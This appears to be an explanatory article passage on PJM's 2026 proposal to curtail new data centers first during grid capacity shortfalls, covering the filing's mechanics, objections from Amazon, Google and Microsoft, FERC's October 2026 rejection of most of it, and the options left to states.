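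Under the July version, utilities would pay large loads for verified cuts at a rate approved by FERC, and states would decide who funded the payments and which data centers qualified. The board also reversed its January decision to keep these large loads in the capacity auction's demand. It had reasoned that removing them would shift their costs to other customers without lowering the price. In July it decided to exclude new large loads that had not arranged their own supply, starting with the 2029/2030 delivery year, so that existing customers would not pay higher prices because of them.

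PJM filed the plan with FERC on August 13. Each zone's share of a cut would depend on how much new large load it had without new supply, according to Data Center Frontier. If one zone had 3,000 megawatts of such load, another had 1,000, and PJM were 600 megawatts short, the first would have to cut 450 megawatts and the second 150. Other zones would cut nothing, and demand response would stay available in case the shortage grew.

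Patel (2026) explains in *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* that only the uncovered part of a data center's demand would be subject to early cuts. If a 500-megawatt data center had contracted for enough new capacity to cover 300 megawatts, the other 200 could be cut early. A data center could also avoid early cuts if the backstop procurement covered its needs. PJM would keep a registry of large loads, recording their size, supply arrangements and backup generators. To prevent a company from dividing one site into smaller connections, the definition of a large load would count all the demand at a site within a one-mile radius.

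#### The objections and the replies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft had already called PJM's 2025 version discriminatory and asked for any cuts to be voluntary. A new data center and an older factory that each draw 100 megawatts put the same strain on the grid. Growing factories and suburbs never had to supply their own power plants.

PJM replied that the scale is different. In its August filing, it attributed 30,000 of the 32,000 megawatts of forecast demand growth from 2024 to 2030 to data centers, the American Public Power Association reported. The board argued that new large loads without enough supply should not make service less reliable for existing customers. The new loads could still choose ordinary service if they brought new capacity. This is a good argument for treating fast-growing demand differently while supply is short, but a less convincing reason to treat a data center differently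 from one that opened a year earlier and may not have brought any capacity either.

The companies offered other help. Google, Amazon and Microsoft joined two power plant owners and a demand response company in proposing ideas for a backstop procurement. The Data Center Coalition worked with four governors and two utility companies on a plan for data centers to bring their own generation. These proposals would add supply, but a new gas plant takes years to build. If a shortage comes before it opens, some customers will still have to lose power first.

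The strongest practical argument for PJM's plan is that most data centers have backup generators and most homes do not. But PJM would have ordered these cuts at alert level 1, and some backup generators have air permits that let them run for demand response only at level 2 or above. A data center with such a permit might have had to shut down computers, move work to another region or get an exemption.

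PJM also said that cuts would be infrequent and short, but that depends on how large the shortage becomes. In the worst case in the study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator, PJM would run short of power on more than 13 days a year by 2030.

#### FERC's response

FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, 2026. It accepted the registry and the definition of a large load, according to Troutman Energy Report. It rejected the early cuts and the related rules on bringing new capacity because either they appeared to fall outside its jurisdiction or PJM had not shown they were reasonable and free of undue discrimination.

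PJM had tried to avoid the jurisdiction problem by letting states and utilities choose the customers. But the plan would still have required utilities to create a special class of service for certain retail customers, and federal law leaves retail service to the states. FERC's finding on discrimination was narrower than the technology companies' objection. It found that PJM had not proved its case, which leaves open whether a better-supported plan could treat new data centers differently.

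FERC's decision left the matter largely to the states, according to a news summary in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). In March, FERC had also declined to let PJM refuse data centers, saying it was considering the issues in other proceedings, RTO Insider reported. PJM therefore still has no region-wide rule for cutting data centers first.

States and utilities could still write rules that cut power to new data centers first, because PJM's load-dump instructions let each utility choose the order of customers. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires new loads of 75 megawatts or more to be able to reduce their use or disconnect when the grid operator orders power cuts. In PJM, 13 states and Washington, D.C., would each have to decide whether to adopt a rule. A state with few data centers would gain little from one, and a state trying to attract them might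 worry that they would go elsewhere.

Differing state rules would also be less useful than a regional rule. If Virginia required data centers to cut their power use first and Ohio did not, Ohio households could lose power in a shortage while Virginia households kept theirs. State rules would normally apply only after PJM had ordered a cut, so demand response customers would still have to reduce their use first.

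PJM's next proposal, the November Fast Energization plan, could help new plants open sooner, but it would not determine who loses power in a shortage. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that other grid operators' filings concentrated on flexible demand, rules for bringing new capacity and clearer costs. Unless states act or FERC accepts a new plan before June 2027, utilities will still be using their current load-shedding priorities when the first delivery year with a capacity shortfall begins.
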